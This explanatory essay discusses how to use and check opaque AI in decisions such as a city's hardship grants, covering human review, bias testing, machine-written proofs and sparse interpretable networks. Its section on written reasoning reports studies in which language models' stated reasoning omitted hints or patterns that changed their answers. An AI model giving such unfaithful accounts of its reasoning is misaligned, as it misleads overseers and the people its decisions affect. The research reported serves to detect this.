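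He gives three examples of better roles. In one, an AI suggests what might be wrong with a patient who may have sepsis and which tests would reduce the uncertainty. The doctor then decides from the test results. In another, a radiologist and an AI read each mammogram independently, and either can send the woman for more tests. In the third, a health insurer's AI pays the claims it scores highly. Employees decide the rest without the AI's advice, and the company regularly checks the automatic payments.

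The city could copy the insurer. Suppose the language model approves 7,000 letters and passes the other 5,000 to the caseworkers, who don't see its output. Reviewing those letters takes 2,500 hours, which two people can manage, and everyone the caseworkers refuse can hear why from the person who decided.

Those reasons would be real in one sense. If a caseworker refuses a man because his savings are above the limit, that is why she refused him. But he would have received the grant if the model had approved his letter, and she can't tell him why it didn't, which could hide discrimination.

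| | Native speakers | Second-language speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who don't qualify | 200 | 200 |
| Approved by the model, of whom don't qualify | 700, of whom 100 | 400, of whom 20 |
| Passed to caseworkers, of whom don't qualify | 300, of whom 100 | 600, of whom 180 |
| Refused by caseworkers | 100 | 180 |

The caseworkers make no mistakes, and every reason they give is true. Yet second-language speakers are refused almost twice as often, because the model sends more of their letters for a proper check. The city can discover this only by comparing the groups and having caseworkers review a random sample of the automatic approvals.

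The model's decisions can also affect the caseworkers indirectly. They know that the model approved none of the letters in their pile, and may read them more suspiciously. The insurer tries to prevent this by describing such claims as complicated ones that need human attention. The city could test for this effect by secretly adding 200 letters that the model had approved. If caseworkers refuse 20 of them, but colleagues who read the same letters in an unsorted pile refuse only 10, caseworkers are judging letters more harshly because of the pile they are in.

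The bank could also let its network approve 9,000 out of 10,000 applicants and have officers decide the other 1,000 without seeing the estimated risks. At five minutes each, those decisions would take 83 hours. The bank would lose any accuracy advantage the network has over its officers on those 1,000 files. Approvals can also do harm. A borrower may later wish the bank had refused her a loan she can't repay, whereas Buijsman says that nobody needs to contest an approved insurance claim.

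Under this arrangement, the AI is still needed because it does most of the work. Explaining its output becomes largely redundant, since nobody is refused based on that output alone.

### Having the model write a table or a program

The city could instead use the language model to write questions that people can read, and base its decisions on the answers. It might give the model 2,000 old letters with the caseworkers' decisions and ask for yes-or-no questions that separate the grants from the refusals. The model might propose "Has the landlord given notice?" and "Has the household lost an income in the past three months?" Caseworkers would strike out unacceptable questions, such as whether the letter is well written. The city could then use the old decisions to set points for the remaining questions, as the bank did for its table.

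The city no longer needs the language model if applicants answer the questions on a form. If they keep writing letters, the model has to answer the questions from the letters, and that step stays opaque. But the model can quote the sentence that supports each answer, and an applicant can see whether "my landlord has given me until May" means she has received notice. With twelve questions and a 2 percent chance of error on each, about 22 percent of letters would have at least one wrong answer, so the city should let applicants correct the answers before it decides.

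The table will miss anything the questions don't cover, like the savings club that no loan officer had thought of, so the city has to test how much this matters. If the table agrees with the caseworkers as often as the language model does, it is a good enough interpretable model, and the language model helped to find it. Robbins assumed that anyone who can check the considerations could also write the rules. Here the opaque model does the writing and people only check it, so the model becomes redundant once the writing is done.

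The model can also write a program. Suppose the city gives a grant to every household with a monthly income below 900 euros plus 400 for each person after the first, but the model's code mistakenly reads only the first digit of the household's size. A family of ten should qualify with any income below 4,500 euros, but the program counts them as one person and refuses them if they earn 900 or more. Tests on households of one to eight people would all pass. A proof that the program pays everyone who qualifies would have to cover households of every size, so nobody could complete one until the mistake was fixed.

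### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported using Claude to write proofs of this kind for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. They started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude turned 239 starting points for such tests into statements that the program will exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without crashing, misusing memory or failing any of its own internal checks.

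The work took a few weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that such proofs used to take years of expert effort, and that Claude found bugs along the way that had gone undetected for years.

Nobody will read the proofs, because they are too long. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives their length in its title, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. Reading even the smaller number, at one line a second, would take 31 years of full-time work. But a computer can check the proofs, as in mathematics. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers proofs one of the best uses of language models, because if a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

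A proof written for a computer may not help people understand a theorem. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a 13-million-line version that Claude wrote in 11 days. Wiles's proof is still the better one to read for understanding why the theorem is true.

For software, people have to check the description of the machine as well as the statement of the theorem, and both can be long. Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the code behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that these proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including a description of how the processor behaves. Those lines are about 1/250 as much to read as the proofs, but a mistake in them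 could undermine every proof that relies on them. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) concludes that the hard part is now deciding what to prove.

Keles would like people to say which properties of a program have been proved, instead of calling it "formally verified". The proofs for the 123 libraries assume that each program runs by itself on one type of processor with a fixed amount of memory. They also don't rule out other kinds of bug, so a library that never crashed could pass even if it turned every photograph upside down.

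He also thinks that the closer software is to its users, the harder it is to define what would make it correct. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which no formula exists. The city's income rule is like the engine because anyone can state it in a line, while "real hardship" is more like the seat. A proof could guarantee that a program applies the income rule to everyone, but not that 900 euros is a fair limit or that a letter about a dying mother describes hardship.

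When people can state exactly what they want, they no longer need an explanation of the AI. They still need Claude, because no one has yet found another way to write 180 million lines in a few weeks.

### Networks with fewer connections

All these arrangements work around the language model, but some researchers are trying to make the network itself readable. In an ordinary network, each neuron (a small unit of calculation) has many connections, and most neurons don't stand for anything people would recognise. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the strongest connections to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, about one connection in 1,000 remained.

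They then gave the models 20 simple tasks. For each task, they froze parts of the network at their average values, as many as they could without spoiling the result. The remaining parts form a circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. Freezing the few parts inside a circuit instead severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

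One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer finds the detected mark earlier in the text and copies its type.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The model averages the number of opening brackets over all the text so far. Suppose it uses two closing brackets whenever the average is above 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten pieces of text give 0.2, so it correctly closes with two. But if the inner list is long, the same two brackets in 40 pieces of text give 0.05, so it wrongly closes with one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, then found it in the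 full model and in ordinary networks of similar ability. Few after-the-fact explanations have let anyone predict a fault this way.

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability, both to train and to run. If an ordinary model could read one of the city's letters for a cent, a sparse one would cost between 1 and 10 euros per letter. The city might be willing to pay that, but it would need a far more capable sparse model than these. Gao and colleagues hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, but think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They also spent about a day of work on each of the three circuits they explained in detail, and they had picked tasks that looked simple.

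*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that people can explain many of the surviving connections one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary networks. That is progress, though someone who understood every connection might still not understand how the network works as a whole.

Other researchers trace the calculations inside ordinary networks. They translate the network's activity into features that people can recognise, then map how these features affect one another. Gao and colleagues report that one such method produced circuits with hundreds of thousands of connections. Another method works on commercial language models, but its maps are clear only if each covers a single input, and they don't fully explain what determines which earlier words the model uses. The maps may also partly reflect the translation instead of the network. Rudin makes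 the same objection to explaining one model with another.

Gao and colleagues began to combine the two approaches by training a sparse network to match an ordinary one layer by layer. They changed the part of the sparse network that represents the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the ordinary network, which then became much more likely to use the other mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect. They suggest applying the method to narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, because reading a whole large model would take too many resources.

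So far, the redundancy argument fits this research fairly well. People can read the circuits for tasks they could have programmed without a neural network, such as closing quotation marks, which takes one line of code. Work on turning whole networks into code is also at an early stage. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, which Gao and colleagues cite, Friedman and colleagues (2023) trained networks whose circuits resemble short programs. If these methods ever worked for a task like reading the city's letters, they would make after-the-fact explanations redundant, and perhaps most of the network too. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

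### Reasons that the model writes itself

A language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers. For one of the city's letters, it might write that the applicant has lost her job, has two children and has no savings, and should therefore receive the grant. This written reasoning is far easier to read than a circuit, but it may not be what produced the answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They showed models several example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer,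 Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, but users can't assume that they do.

The city could run a similar test by submitting 1,000 letters twice, changing only the applicants' names. If the model approves 620 letters with one set of names and 560 with the other, and its reasoning never mentions names, the reasoning omits a factor that changed at least 60 decisions.

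Written reasons can still be useful as something to check, as Fok and Weld describe. If the stated reason is that an applicant has no savings, a caseworker can look at the bank statement. Such checks establish whether this applicant qualifies, but not whether the model would have approved the same letter from someone else. And if the caseworker checks the facts and rules for every refusal, she is making those decisions herself, so the model's recommendation is redundant for those letters, though its summary may save her time.

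### Accepting opacity and testing the results

If the city wants the language model to refuse people by itself, it has to defend a system whose decisions it can't explain. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (Herrera and Calderón, 2025) proposes three steps: remove avoidable opacity, limit the use of what remains opaque, and rely on trustworthy institutions to oversee it.

They illustrate the first step with a welfare agency whose rejections nobody can understand. Auditors trace the problem to unclear language, missing documents and the lack of an appeal process, so the agency starts giving specific reasons, citing the rules and offering appeals. The second step resembles their example of a hospital that uses an opaque model to read chest X-rays. The hospital doesn't let the model work alone, records every diagnostic decision, and lets patients consult a human expert.

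For the third step, they compare AI to vaccines, which people trust without understanding the biochemistry. The comparison works better for the hospital than for the city. Researchers can count infections in a vaccine trial, but no later event shows who deserved a hardship grant, so the city can only compare the model with its caseworkers. If the two caseworkers agree on 85 percent of letters, and the model agrees with each about as often, it does roughly as well as a third caseworker would, though it may also reproduce their prejudices.

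Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel call for testing before and after a system goes into use, checks by independent auditors, liability for harm, and a fallback such as human oversight. They add that testing must not become an excuse for opacity where explanations are practical. They also consider interpretable systems unsuitable for high-stakes use until they have been tested.

The amount of testing needed depends on how rare the worst mistakes are. Suppose the city checks 300 of the model's decisions and finds no serious mistakes. If the true rate were 1 percent, the city would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding none, so it can't confidently rule out 120 serious mistakes a year. To rule out a rate of 0.1 percent with the same confidence, it would need to check 3,000 decisions and find none.

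The city also has to keep testing, because the supplier may change the model and a recession may change the letters. Each month, caseworkers could decide 100 random letters without seeing the model's answers. If the model normally gets 2 percent wrong, and the city investigates whenever it finds five or more mistakes, it would have a false alarm in about 5 percent of months. If the error rate rose to 8 percent, the city would have about a 91 percent chance of noticing within the first month. This takes 50 hours a month, a tenth of the work of reading every letter.

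Decisions are also hard to appeal without reasons. Buijsman discusses a proposal by Henin and Le Métayer that would let an applicant suggest a different rule for deciding cases like hers and would require a defense of the system's rule in response. He doubts that this would work for an opaque model, because nobody knows what rule it follows.

The city could avoid this problem by having a caseworker decide each appeal afresh, without the model. Anyone who appealed would then get a decision with reasons, but Buijsman would give reasons to everyone the city refuses, even if they don't appeal. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 400 people a year and 60 of them appeal. Even if the caseworkers correct all 60 mistakes, 340 people go without money they were entitled to, and those least able to write a second letter are probably overrepresented among them. Caseworkers would need 2,500 hours to decide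 all of the roughly 5,000 letters that the model doesn't approve. The city already has those hours, so it has little reason to let the model refuse anyone.

An emergency dispatcher doesn't have time for that alternative, so an opaque model is easier to accept in dispatch, especially because later events show how often the model was right.
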